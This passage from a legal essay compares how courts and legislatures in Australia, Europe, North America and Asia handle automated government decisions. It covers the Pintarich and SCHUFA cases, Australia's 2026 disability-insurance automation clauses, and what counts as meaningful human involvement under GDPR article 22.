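The case is narrower than it may seem, because the ATO did not claim that its system had the power to cancel interest. The computer had only composed a letter for an official who had not made up his mind. The court also refused to let Pintarich argue contract and estoppel (a rule that can hold people to statements on which others have relied) because he raised them too late. Those arguments might have helped him without requiring the court to define a decision.

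### The mental-process test and the disability claim

The majority's test gives some awkward results when applied to the five ways of handling the disability claim.

When software only calculates the weekly rate, the test is easily met because the officer has already concluded that the claimant qualifies and how much care she needs. If a fault put the wrong rate in the letter, the agency could rely on the statutory formula to correct it. An officer who relies on an AI summary also reaches a conclusion. If the summary leaves out the sister's letter, the refusal is still a decision, though it may be unlawful because the officer missed relevant evidence.

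When AI recommends the outcome, whether the officer has reached a conclusion depends on what she does before accepting the recommendation. If she reads the file and agrees, she has reached one. If she accepts sixty recommendations a day without opening the files, it is hard to say whether she has. She would fail the test applied by the trial judge in *Pintarich*, who expected an officer to turn her attention to the application and the reasons given for it, but she might pass the looser test that the majority used on appeal.

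Suppose the system's refusal stands unless an official stops it within five days. An officer opens one claimant's file and lets the refusal go out, but nobody opens a second claimant's file. Both receive identical letters. Only the first claimant has received a decision, and neither can tell whether an officer opened her file.

If an AI system decides alone and no statute allows it, nobody has reached a conclusion about the claimant. The agency's head did not reach one in advance by approving the system, though the agency could argue that she did. She concluded only that the system was good enough to use, and she had never heard of this claimant, whereas Celantano had at least spoken to Pintarich.

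A finding of "no decision" can sometimes help someone whose claim a machine has refused. Her claim is still pending, and Australian law lets her ask a court to review the agency's failure to decide it. But she may lose a right of appeal that exists only against decisions. If the machine granted her claim, she is in Pintarich's position, and the agency may be able to withdraw the grant.

The test is also a weak indicator of effective authority. An officer might study a file for an hour and conclude that the claimant qualifies, but accept the machine's refusal because she cannot find a manager to countersign. Her mental activity would not have given her control over the outcome.

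Kerr's approach handles these cases better because it separates whether there is a decision from whether that decision is lawful. A refusal by an unauthorised machine could then be a decision that the claimant is entitled to have a court set aside because the wrong decider made it. This goes somewhat beyond his dissent, which relied on Celantano's having authority. He said that a tax demand from a dog catcher would not count even as an apparent decision, and an agency might argue that the same is true of a refusal by unauthorised software.

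### *Baumgarten* and the view from outside

In February 2026 the Federal Court of Australia moved closer to Kerr's approach in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*. An official at the country's online safety regulator had received a complaint about a post on X by Celine Baumgarten. The official thought the post probably fell short of the legal threshold for a removal notice, and she had no authority to issue one. But she asked X to take the post down, using X's portal for legal requests and citing the Online Safety Act. X blocked it in Australia a little over an hour later. When Baumgarten asked a tribunal to review the removal, the regulator argued that it had only made an informal request, so there was no decision to review.

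The court disagreed. The official's intention was relevant but not decisive, and the tribunal could look at the objective facts, including how X had understood the message. Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, thinks this may stop agencies from avoiding review by arguing that an automated output involved no human mental process. The law firm Moray & Agnew, in *Actions speak louder than intent*, advises caution in relying on *Pintarich*.

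The judges did not overrule Pintarich, however. Two of them saw no direct inconsistency with it and declined to discuss Kerr's remarks about decisions made without human thought. The third, Justice Horan, distinguished it partly because Pintarich had wanted to stop the ATO from deciding again, whereas Baumgarten wanted a review. In Baumgarten's case, a person had also decided to send the message to X and had sent it. For now, an Australian claimant might be able to treat a machine's letter as a decision when she asks a tribunal to review it, but not when she asks the agency to honour it.

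A 2026 New Zealand case suggests a similar conclusion. Ministry of Justice software had produced an inaccurate record of a man's convictions, and the High Court held that the process was "essentially mechanical" and so not open to judicial review. According to Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*, the Court of Appeal thought producing such records was an exercise of executive power, which courts must be able to review. The court did not finally decide the point because the ministry had already corrected the errors.

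### Express authority and deeming clauses

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by providing that a computer may make the decision and that the decision counts as one made by a named person. The second provision is a deeming clause, which creates attributed authority. Australia's social security legislation contains both provisions.

OPC requires both. The provision must also set out which actions the system may take, and agencies must consult the Attorney-General's Department before requesting a draft. The best nominee depends on who holds the power under the rest of the scheme. OPC insists on a natural person, but its list of usual nominees includes "the entity itself" where a body has its own legal personality, which seems to weaken the reason for naming a human being. The note, last updated in March 2026, is drafting advice and not official policy, so a statute that ignored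 it would still be valid.

Suppose the disability statute now has both clauses, and the system refuses a claim that nobody at the agency has looked at. The grant of authority gave the system the power to refuse it. The deeming clause makes the refusal the agency head's decision in law, so the agency cannot argue that nobody decided. If the system grants a claim, the same clause makes it much harder for the agency to disown the result because no officer considered it.

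Neither clause gives the claim any human consideration. This can matter legally, because many powers depend on an official being "satisfied" of something. The tax law in *Pintarich* was of this kind, and the majority saw no sign that Celantano had been satisfied of any of the grounds for cancelling interest, though they did not need to rely on that. If the disability statute requires the agency head to be satisfied that a condition substantially limits daily life, a clause that makes the refusal her decision does not clearly make her satisfied or unsatisfied of anything. The drafter could extend the fiction to her state of mind. But a court that then asked what she had taken into account would have to look for the answer in the software. (Whether she can properly answer for such a refusal is a further question.)

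A power to replace the system's output can restore some human control. Australia's Migration Act, for example, lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision when a computer program was not working correctly. Such a power gives a human effective authority only over the claims that somebody notices have gone wrong. OPC asks agencies to work out how the power would fit with the ordinary routes of review, including whether the claimant can seek merits review of the substituted decision.

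A deeming clause would not necessarily have helped Pintarich either, because it treats decisions made by an authorised system as the official's own. The ATO could still have argued that a letter-generating program had made no decision about interest and had only produced a letter that misstated what an officer was doing.

### Spain and the United States

Spain relies less on the fiction that a human made the decision. Article 41 of its Law 40/2015 requires an authority, before it fully automates an administrative act, to designate the body or bodies responsible for the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. The authority must also identify the body to be treated as responsible if someone challenges the result.

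This is closer to what Butler wants, because it assigns responsibility for the design as well as the outcome. Unlike an Australian deeming clause, it also doesn't require anyone to pretend that a senior official decided the case. But a claimant may find a public body harder to hold to account than a named officeholder, and the body that defines the specifications may leave the important choices to a contractor. Spain also leaves more of the choice about what to automate to the executive. In central government, the head of the competent body can authorise automation by a published resolution, without going back to parliament for each type of decision.

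The American doctrine of subdelegation concerns an agency passing on power that Congress has given it. In the leading modern case, *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal communications regulator had let state commissions decide when telephone companies must open parts of their networks to competitors. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that courts should presume an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. To subdelegate to outsiders, the agency must show that Congress authorised it. Outsiders may still supply facts and advice if the agency makes the final decision.

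Software fits neither category well. A program that the agency's staff wrote and control looks like a tool of its subordinates, or like a calculator. A commercial model that a vendor trained, and can change without asking the agency, looks more like an outsider. The court distrusted outsiders because they blur the lines of accountability and may not share the agency's view of the national interest. The accountability concern applies strongly to a vendor's model, so it seems safer for an agency to plan around the presumption against outsiders. But if an officer signs each result, the agency will say that it only took advice, and American law then has the same weakness that Butler finds in English law.

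American courts also treat the official's state of mind differently from the court in Pintarich's case, which was decided on evidence of what an officer was thinking. In 1936, in a case about fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that the person who decides must consider the evidence and argument. When the same litigation returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not examine how the Secretary of Agriculture had reached his conclusion. Later cases allow such questions mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith. A claimant who suspects that an officer clicked through cases without considering them will therefore struggle to question the officer about it.

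## Which decisions may be automated

Legislatures that let computers make final decisions often limit them to decisions that involve no discretion or evaluative judgement. Discretion is the legal freedom to choose between lawful outcomes. Evaluative judgement means applying a standard that requires weighing, such as "reasonable" or "fit and proper", rather than a fixed criterion. In the disability example, setting the weekly rate involves neither, because the rate follows from the claimant's hours of care. Deciding whether her condition "substantially limits" daily life takes evaluative judgement. If the statute also lets the agency head backdate a payment "where she thinks fit", the decision to backdate is discretionary.

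Under the usual rule, the weekly rate may be automated, but a person must make the other two decisions. When the law fixes the answer, a program that reaches it takes no choice away from anyone. Countries that have adopted some version of this rule differ noticeably in which decisions they allow to be automated.

### Germany, South Korea, Finland and France

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a statute or regulation permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

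"Margin of assessment" covers less than "evaluative judgement" does. German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague statutory word requires, because they assume there is one right answer. An authority has a margin of assessment only in exceptional areas where courts limit their review, such as the marking of examinations. The phrase "substantially limits" would probably not give an authority that margin, so section 35a would not stop a legislature from authorising a machine to apply it.

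The section has other gaps. It covers only full automation, so it does not apply once an official approves the machine's proposal. It is also an ordinary statute, so the federal parliament can depart from it in a more specific one, as it has for social benefits. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it doesn't mention discretion. A German version of the disability claim would fall under that rule. But Section 31a does require the authority to consider facts that a claimant supplies, such as those in the sister's letter, if they matter to her case and the automated process would not pick them up.

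Article 20 of South Korea's General Act on Public Administration (2021) allows an authority to make decisions through fully automated systems, expressly including AI, where a statute provides for it, but not where the authority has discretion. The article does not mention evaluative judgement separately, so the scope of this exception depends largely on whether a court treats a vague standard as a source of discretion.

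An amendment to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023, makes permission to automate depend more on the case than on the statute. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration. If part of the matter does need it, an official must assess that part before the system can complete the decision. People must write the processing rules in advance, which in the Finnish government's view excludes systems that learn their own rules from data. An authority may not use automation to decide a request to correct a decision.

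The Finnish rule is more practical than the German one, because a single legal provision can produce both easy and difficult cases. But it also lets the agency largely set its own limits on automation, and an agency short of staff may underestimate how many matters need individual consideration.

France instead draws the line at algorithms the agency does not control. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect, upheld a law that let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Among other safeguards, the agency had to control the system and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system had been applied to her. The Council concluded that an agency may not rely exclusively on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval.

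A model that an agency trains once, tests and then freezes does not revise its rules while deciding cases, so the common summary of that ruling as a ban on self-learning algorithms is slightly too broad. The duty to explain is the greater obstacle for such a model, and a serious one for today's large language models. Discretion is not the test here, so a French agency could in principle automate a decision that involves some choice, if it had fixed the criteria beforehand and could explain them.

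### Policies, rules and *British Oxygen*

England has no general statute that reserves discretionary decisions for people, but its judges reach a similar position through the rule against fettering. Under this rule, an official with discretion may adopt a policy but must not apply it so rigidly that she stops considering individual cases.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The government could pay grants towards new industrial equipment, but had a policy of refusing them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid thought a department with many similar applications would almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to call a rule. He saw no objection to this, provided the department was "always willing to listen to anyone with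 something new to say".

A program could apply the £25 limit in British Oxygen, but the department would also need a way to receive new arguments and someone with the power to act on them. English law on fettering therefore allows more automation than section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, since discretion does not rule out automation altogether. It is stricter about human decision-makers, though, because it also applies to an officer who always follows a machine's score, whom section 35a does not cover.

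The rule against fettering discretion fits hand-coded systems best. A program with a £25 threshold cannot respond to an argument that the threshold makes no sense for cylinders bought by the hundred thousand. A language model can read that argument and, if its instructions permit, recommend or even make an exception, so it would be odd to call it rigid. An agency that used such a model might defeat a fettering claim and still lose the case because nobody had authorised the model to decide who deserves an exception.

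### Canada's impact levels

A strict rule that allows automation only for decisions without discretion would let a machine cancel a pension but require a person to waive a small library fine. Someone whose pension stops because a program misread a date of birth may not care that the decision involved no discretion. The main rival approach is to classify decisions by their effects on people.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a binding internal policy, not a statute. It has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government revised it in June 2025. It covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, based on its likely effects on matters such as people's rights, health and economic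 interests.

| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | High; hard to reverse and continuing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | A person must make the final decision |

The questionnaire asks whether the system will replace human decisions that need judgement or discretion. A "yes" adds to the score, so discretion counts as one risk among many.

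This approach focuses human attention on the decisions where mistakes do the most harm, which fits the argument from dignity better than the argument from authorisation. If a statute gives a minor discretion to a named official, a low impact score does not authorise a computer to exercise it, and a Canadian department still has to find that legal authority elsewhere.

The scoring can remove the requirement for a human decision without making a wrong decision any less harmful. Systems that score up to 50% of the available risk points are at Level II, and those that score up to 75% are at Level III, where a human must make the decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, through measures such as consultation and data checks, has its risk score reduced by 15%. A system that scores 55% can therefore drop from Level III to Level II. Good data checks may make errors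 less likely, but a claimant who is wrongly refused still loses just as much, and the refusal is just as hard to reverse. Another weakness is that the department answers the questionnaire about its own system.

### Australia's 2026 disability insurance legislation

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). In May the government introduced a bill mainly to slow the growth of the scheme's costs, by a projected A$37.8 billion over four years. One part authorised automation and expressly went beyond the limit that Germany and South Korea had set.

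According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), section 59B allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to arrange in writing for computer programs to take administrative action. That action may include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, all of which the legislation calls "evaluative determinations". A deeming clause treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's own action.

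Before an evaluative determination can be automated, section 59D also requires the chief executive to make a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists circumstances and the result that must always follow from each. The chief executive must be satisfied that the results are consistent with how a chief executive may decide, and that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect. In the department's illustration, circumstances A to D always produce a yes and E to H always produce a no. Any other case goes to a person. For example, a program might approve a claim for a piece of equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan.

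Because a program cannot be "satisfied" of anything, the chief executive can form the required view in advance for a whole class of cases. The program then only checks whether a case belongs to that class.

Decisions under four sections of the NDIS Act could be automated from the start. One section concerns the contents of participants' older-style plans, including how the agency groups supports, and the other three concern claims for payment. The minister can add any other provision of the Act through an instrument that Parliament may disallow. If the provision involves an evaluative determination, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is appropriate. The department was already considering adding the age and residence requirements for joining the scheme.

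The government's best argument for automation is the volume of claims. The agency processes over 660,000 a day, many with the help of computers, and the department says it could not do this by hand. At one minute per claim, each day's claims would take nearly 1,500 officers a full working day. Many of the "states of mind" the law requires are also trivial. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that, among other things, the right person made it, on the right form and in time. The word "satisfied" makes this an evaluative determination, but a computer can settle most of it by checking dates and records. A ban on automating every decision worded this way would stop a good deal of harmless automation.

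That argument covers payments but doesn't explain why the minister needs a power that extends to the rest of the Act. The department says it left out provisions where it had not yet worked out how automation would operate, and that the power lets the minister add them once it has.

### The objections and the text as passed

In a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney titled *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) called the clause on discretion the most radical part of the scheme's automation powers. Australian legislation had 46 provisions for decisions by computer in 2024, but they knew of none that expressly extended to discretionary decisions.

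They recommend a general rule against automating discretion, evaluative judgement or the formation of a state of mind, with an exception where the result clearly benefits the person affected. They illustrate the rule with two versions of a benefit. In the first, everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database qualifies, and a machine can check the list at least as well as a person can. In the second, a citizen must also be at risk of poverty, which somebody has to judge.

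They argue partly that even sophisticated AI can rarely assess individual circumstances with nuance. This is the weaker part of their case, because language models have made it outdated, along with Binns's fourth premise, and section 59D calls for a fixed decision procedure anyway. Their objections about control don't depend on what AI can do. The minister could, in theory, open the entire scheme to automation. Parliament cannot disallow the instruments that contain the decision rules. Only the chief executive can use the new power to replace a program's result with a better one. The chief executive cannot delegate this power, so ordinary staff who spot a mistake cannot use it to correct the result. The chief executive also has no duty to consider a request.

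The department presents the ban on delegation as a safeguard because it leaves one senior person responsible. The ban is sensible for the decision to automate, but it is a strange choice for correcting individual mistakes among hundreds of thousands of daily claims, and Brennan and colleagues are right to expect a bottleneck.

The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations went further in its *Supplementary Submission to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee Inquiry* (2026), asking Parliament to delete the automation part until the government had consulted the community in detail. It also complained that the government kept adding safeguards to the explanatory memorandum, which is not law. The Greens wanted a human to approve every decision, and Parliament's human rights committee remained concerned about the harm wrong decisions could do.

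The government made a partial concession on publicity. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment of 1 July that requires the agency's chief executive to publish a proposed standard operating procedure for certain automated arrangements at least seven days before making it. That gives people time to read the procedure, but hardly enough to get it changed. AFDO asked for accessible formats, including a version in Auslan, the Australian sign language, but the department's account of the final clause mentions neither this requirement nor a duty to respond to comments.

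Further amendments followed in the Senate on 18 August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists changes on kickbacks, whistleblowers, debts and other matters, but none to the automation clauses. Senator David Pocock still found those clauses unacceptable, according to abilityNEWS's *The end of the NDIS*. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and it became law the next day, according to the department's *Introduction into parliament*. The automation part was due to start seven days later.

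The legislation passed with the clause on discretion unchanged. It also requires the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what a chief executive could validly do. If the law already entitles a person to notice of a decision, the notice must mention that a program made it. Breaking either duty does not make the decision invalid. The department argues that thousands of daily payments would otherwise be in doubt. That argument is fair for payments but much less persuasive for refusals, because the missing notice may be the reason that nobody questioned the result.

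### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September, less than three weeks after the NDIS legislation became law, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to regulate automated decisions across the federal government. The Robodebt Royal Commission, which investigated an unlawful automated debt scheme, had recommended a general legal framework in 2023. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Chaney complained that the government had accepted the recommendation but not implemented it.

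Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard combining transparency about where agencies use automation, a fast right to review, and "mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions". The oversight requirement is closer to Canada's approach than to Brennan and colleagues' proposed general rule against automating discretion. Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people, which would free officials for cases that need judgement and empathy.

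The two schemes could treat the same decision differently. Suppose a program rejects a payment for a participant's daily care because the claim would exceed the funding limit in her plan. Under the NDIS legislation, this decision would be ideal for automation because it is arithmetic. A risk-based standard might require a person with the power to override the program, because the participant could be without care next week. The chief executive's existing power to substitute a different result would do little to help her in time, because only one person in the agency can use it.

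### An evaluative standard in five questions

The NDIS legislation assumes that an agency can turn at least some evaluative standards into objective questions. Suppose the agency in the disability example replaces "substantially limits daily life" with a form that has yes-or-no questions about whether the claimant washes, dresses, cooks, takes her medicine and leaves the house on most days. She qualifies if and only if at least three answers are "no", which a program can determine without any judgement.

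Designing the form still took judgement. Someone decided that washing matters as much as leaving the house, that pain doesn't count, and that the threshold should be three. The claimant whose sister is moving abroad answers "yes" to washing and cooking, and the program rejects her claim. Her sister's move is new information, but under the rules already set, it makes no difference.

A useful test is whether any further fact could change the right answer. When the question is whether a claim arrived on an approved form, probably none could, so the fixed question can replace the standard without losing anything. For "substantially limits", almost any fact about someone's life might matter, and the five questions are only a rough guide. Time limits fall in between. The NDIS bill, as introduced, cut the time for claiming payment from two years to 90 days but allowed late claims in exceptional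 circumstances. A program can count the 90 days, but nobody can write a complete list of exceptional circumstances for it to apply.

Section 59D requires the chief executive to be satisfied that, in the listed circumstances, the determination must *always* go a certain way. Taken literally, that would permit very few automatic refusals under an open-ended standard, since some unforeseen claimant would nearly always deserve a different answer. The requirement that the results match how a chief executive may decide also weighs against automatic refusals, because a chief executive with a discretion may not ordinarily refuse to listen. The department will presumably prefer a looser reading, and the courts may eventually have to choose.

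Agencies can avoid much of the problem by having the program approve claims that plainly meet the standard and send all others to an official. The exception for clear benefits that Brennan and colleagues proposed would allow this, and so would the department's equipment example. Wrong approvals cost the public money, but the program never wrongly refuses anyone. This approach saves less staff time than automating refusals as well, and it may save very little if most claims are doubtful.

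Better models make it harder to separate finding a fact from making a judgement. Section 59D depends on whether a program can ascertain that a circumstance exists, and the department's account sets no limit on the kind of program. In 2015 that would have meant checking a date or a price. A current language model can establish whether a doctor's report says that a patient needs help to wash, and people may soon argue that it can establish whether she "needs substantial help". At some point the model would be making a judgement that should already have been made in the instrument. An agency should therefore ask whether two careful people could read the same file and reasonably disagree about the circumstance. If they could, the question is evaluative, however reliably the model answers it.

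### Discretion exercised by the designers

The five-question form also shows that discretion can disappear from individual decisions but remain in the agency. The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this in their 2002 paper *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, officials meet people and use their own judgement. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials still handle cases but fill in computer forms that steer the result. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the computer decides and officials no longer deal with most individual cases.

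Bovens and Zouridis traced these stages in the Dutch student grants agency and in the enforcement of traffic fines. By the last stage, important choices had passed to the people who translated legislation into software, such as legal staff, policy staff and system designers. They had to decide what an ambiguous term meant before the program could run, and their answer then applied to every student in the country.

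This creates a problem for a rule like section 35a, because an agency could adopt a detailed policy, build it into a program and then argue that no discretion remains when the program decides a claim. German lawyers disagree about how far to accept that argument. The better answer seems to be that the statute still gives the authority a choice, whatever policy the authority has adopted. Otherwise an agency could remove the limit by making its policy more rigid, and the English rule against fettering discretion forbids that kind of rigidity.

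Exercising discretion once, when the rules are set, has advantages. A published threshold applies equally to everyone, and it is easier to challenge than the private habits of two hundred officers. The Australian legislation does this better than most because it makes the chief executive personally responsible for the decision rules and puts them on a public register, which comes close to what Butler proposed. This only works if the chief executive understands the choices in those rules. A chief executive who signs forty pages of a contractor's decision logic without understanding it is in much the same position as an officer who approves sixty recommendations a day without scrutiny, except that the signature affects every case at once.

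Even a conscientious designer can only settle the cases she has foreseen. Deciding those in advance can be a good use of discretion, but other cases need someone who can still depart from the rule. The Finnish legislation and Lord Reid's speech both reflect this need in different ways.

These limits help little when an official remains in the process but cannot depart from the result. Brennan and colleagues give the example of the new NDIS support needs assessments, which the government announced in September 2025. An assessor interviews the participant using a tool called I-CAN, which generates a funding and support plan. By their account, staff could no longer amend the plan, only request a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said that this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. The new legislation allows for that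 view, since a note to section 59B confirms that a program that merely assists a decision-maker generally needs no special authority.

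## When the law treats a decision as made by a machine

European data protection law has a test for claims, like the NDIS spokesperson's, that a process isn't automated because people take part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Whether its special safeguards apply therefore depends partly on how much a person does in reaching the decision.

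### The conditions and exceptions in article 22

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gives binding interpretations of the GDPR. The leading judgment on article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved. Article 22 applies only if a case meets three conditions:

- There is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but the CJEU reads it broadly enough to include any act that changes a person's legal position or affects her to a similar degree.
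- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like someone's health, work performance or reliability.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or "similarly significantly affects" her. Refusing a disability claim has a legal effect. The GDPR's own example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

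A public body's decision about someone's rights nearly always has legal effects, so disputes about administrative decisions tend to concern the other two conditions.

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations: when a contract with the person makes it necessary, when she explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the third. A benefit agency has no contract with its claimants, and someone who depends on the money can hardly refuse consent freely. If the decision uses health data, as any disability claim does, the agency also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and is proportionate to it.

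The CJEU held that article 22, although worded as a right, is a prohibition in principle, so an agency without an exception breaks the law even if no claimant objects. Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's views and a way to contest the decision, but only for decisions based on contract or consent. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the same three safeguards.

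### *SCHUFA*: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

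OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and SCHUFA produced that result by automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with bad scores "in almost all cases". The score therefore significantly affected applicants such as OQ even before the bank acted on it.

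The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. The bank might owe her the information but would generally not have it. Companies could then avoid article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another formally make the decision.

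SCHUFA therefore needed an exception for the scoring itself. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a provision of German data protection law supplied one. That court had serious doubts, because the provision regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The judgment weakens the idea that whoever acts last makes the decision, an idea Butler criticises in the English delegation cases. The CJEU accepted that the bank acted last but still treated the earlier score as a decision. In effect, it gave more weight to effective authority than to formal authority. It did not say that the bank made no decision, so a single refusal may involve two decisions by two organisations.

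The court left open how strongly someone must draw on a score. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, whether the score counted as a decision was the least clear of the three conditions, and the CJEU resolved it by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The only available measure is therefore "in almost all cases", which is awkward to apply. If disability officers refuse 97% of the claims that a system recommends refusing, they may be clicking through without reading, or they may be reading every file carefully and finding that the system is usually right. A conscientious officer will agree more often with a more accurate system, so a high rate of agreement alone can't show who is deciding.

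### The Austrian jobseekers

*SCHUFA* involved two companies, and part of the court's reasoning depended on the split between them. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) applied the ruling to a public body that ran its own system and employed the people who used it.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) concerned AMAS, a tool the Austrian employment service had been developing since 2016. AMAS calculated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a given number of days within a set period. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case. It did not use motivation, debt, addiction or housing. It then sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium or low chances. An adviser would discuss the result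 with the jobseeker and make the final assignment.

The employment service planned to make the tool compulsory for advisers from January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless the service found a proper legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court, a lower court despite its name, lifted the ban that December. It reasoned that article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, whereas the service's guidelines left the final decision to advisers. The authority had warned that shorter advice sessions would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court replied that whether the service would enforce its own rules was a separate question.

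The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. The court reasoned that article 22 could still apply even though the adviser had the final word, since the lender in *SCHUFA* had the final word too. A purely formal separation between the calculation and the decision made no difference. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely *exclusively* on AMAS, but the score could still be decisive.

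The court sent the case back without finally deciding whether AMAS was lawful, because the lower court had made no findings about what other factors advisers considered or how much weight those factors carried. If the tool did fall under article 22, the employment service's permission to process personal data would not be enough to let it automate decisions. Its governing statute listed in detail the data it could collect, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw no provision in it that authorised automated decisions with the necessary safeguards.

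The employment service won the second round. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that AMAS did not breach article 22, because advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court relied on these features:

- Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first, and had to depart from the score when their own assessment differed.
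- The system could not overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Advisers could see a detailed explanation of each classification and ask a colleague to check its plausibility.
- Managers could see how often advisers changed the result, and could step in if someone accepted scores routinely.

By the time of the ruling, the employment service had already deleted everything connected with AMAS, in autumn 2020, at a cost of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project and that one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations used then. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but it could support only the use of similar tools. The court allowed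 no ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

The 2025 ruling is useful as a list of what a court looks for, but it provides little evidence of how advisers behave under pressure. AMAS never got beyond a pilot, so the court largely had to predict how advisers would use the tool if it were compulsory. It found no indication that they would treat the score as decisive, even though the data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations.

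### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The phrase "meaningful human involvement" comes from the regulators who interpret article 22, not from the article itself. In joint guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid article 22 by adding token human involvement. They said the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. That person also needs enough time to do this.

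The Austrian advisers did well on authority, since they had a duty to depart from scores they disagreed with and their corrections stood. Their training gave them competence, and the interviews gave them information that AMAS lacked. Time is the easiest of the four to lose. An agency can meet the test when a court examines it and fail a year later because it has doubled each adviser's caseload, even if its guidelines haven't changed.

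The disability officer who handles sixty claims a day has too little time to review each one properly, and she also lacks authority if a manager can stop her from departing from the system's recommendation. An agency that adds her to the process to avoid article 22 is probably still subject to it.

### The UK's articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

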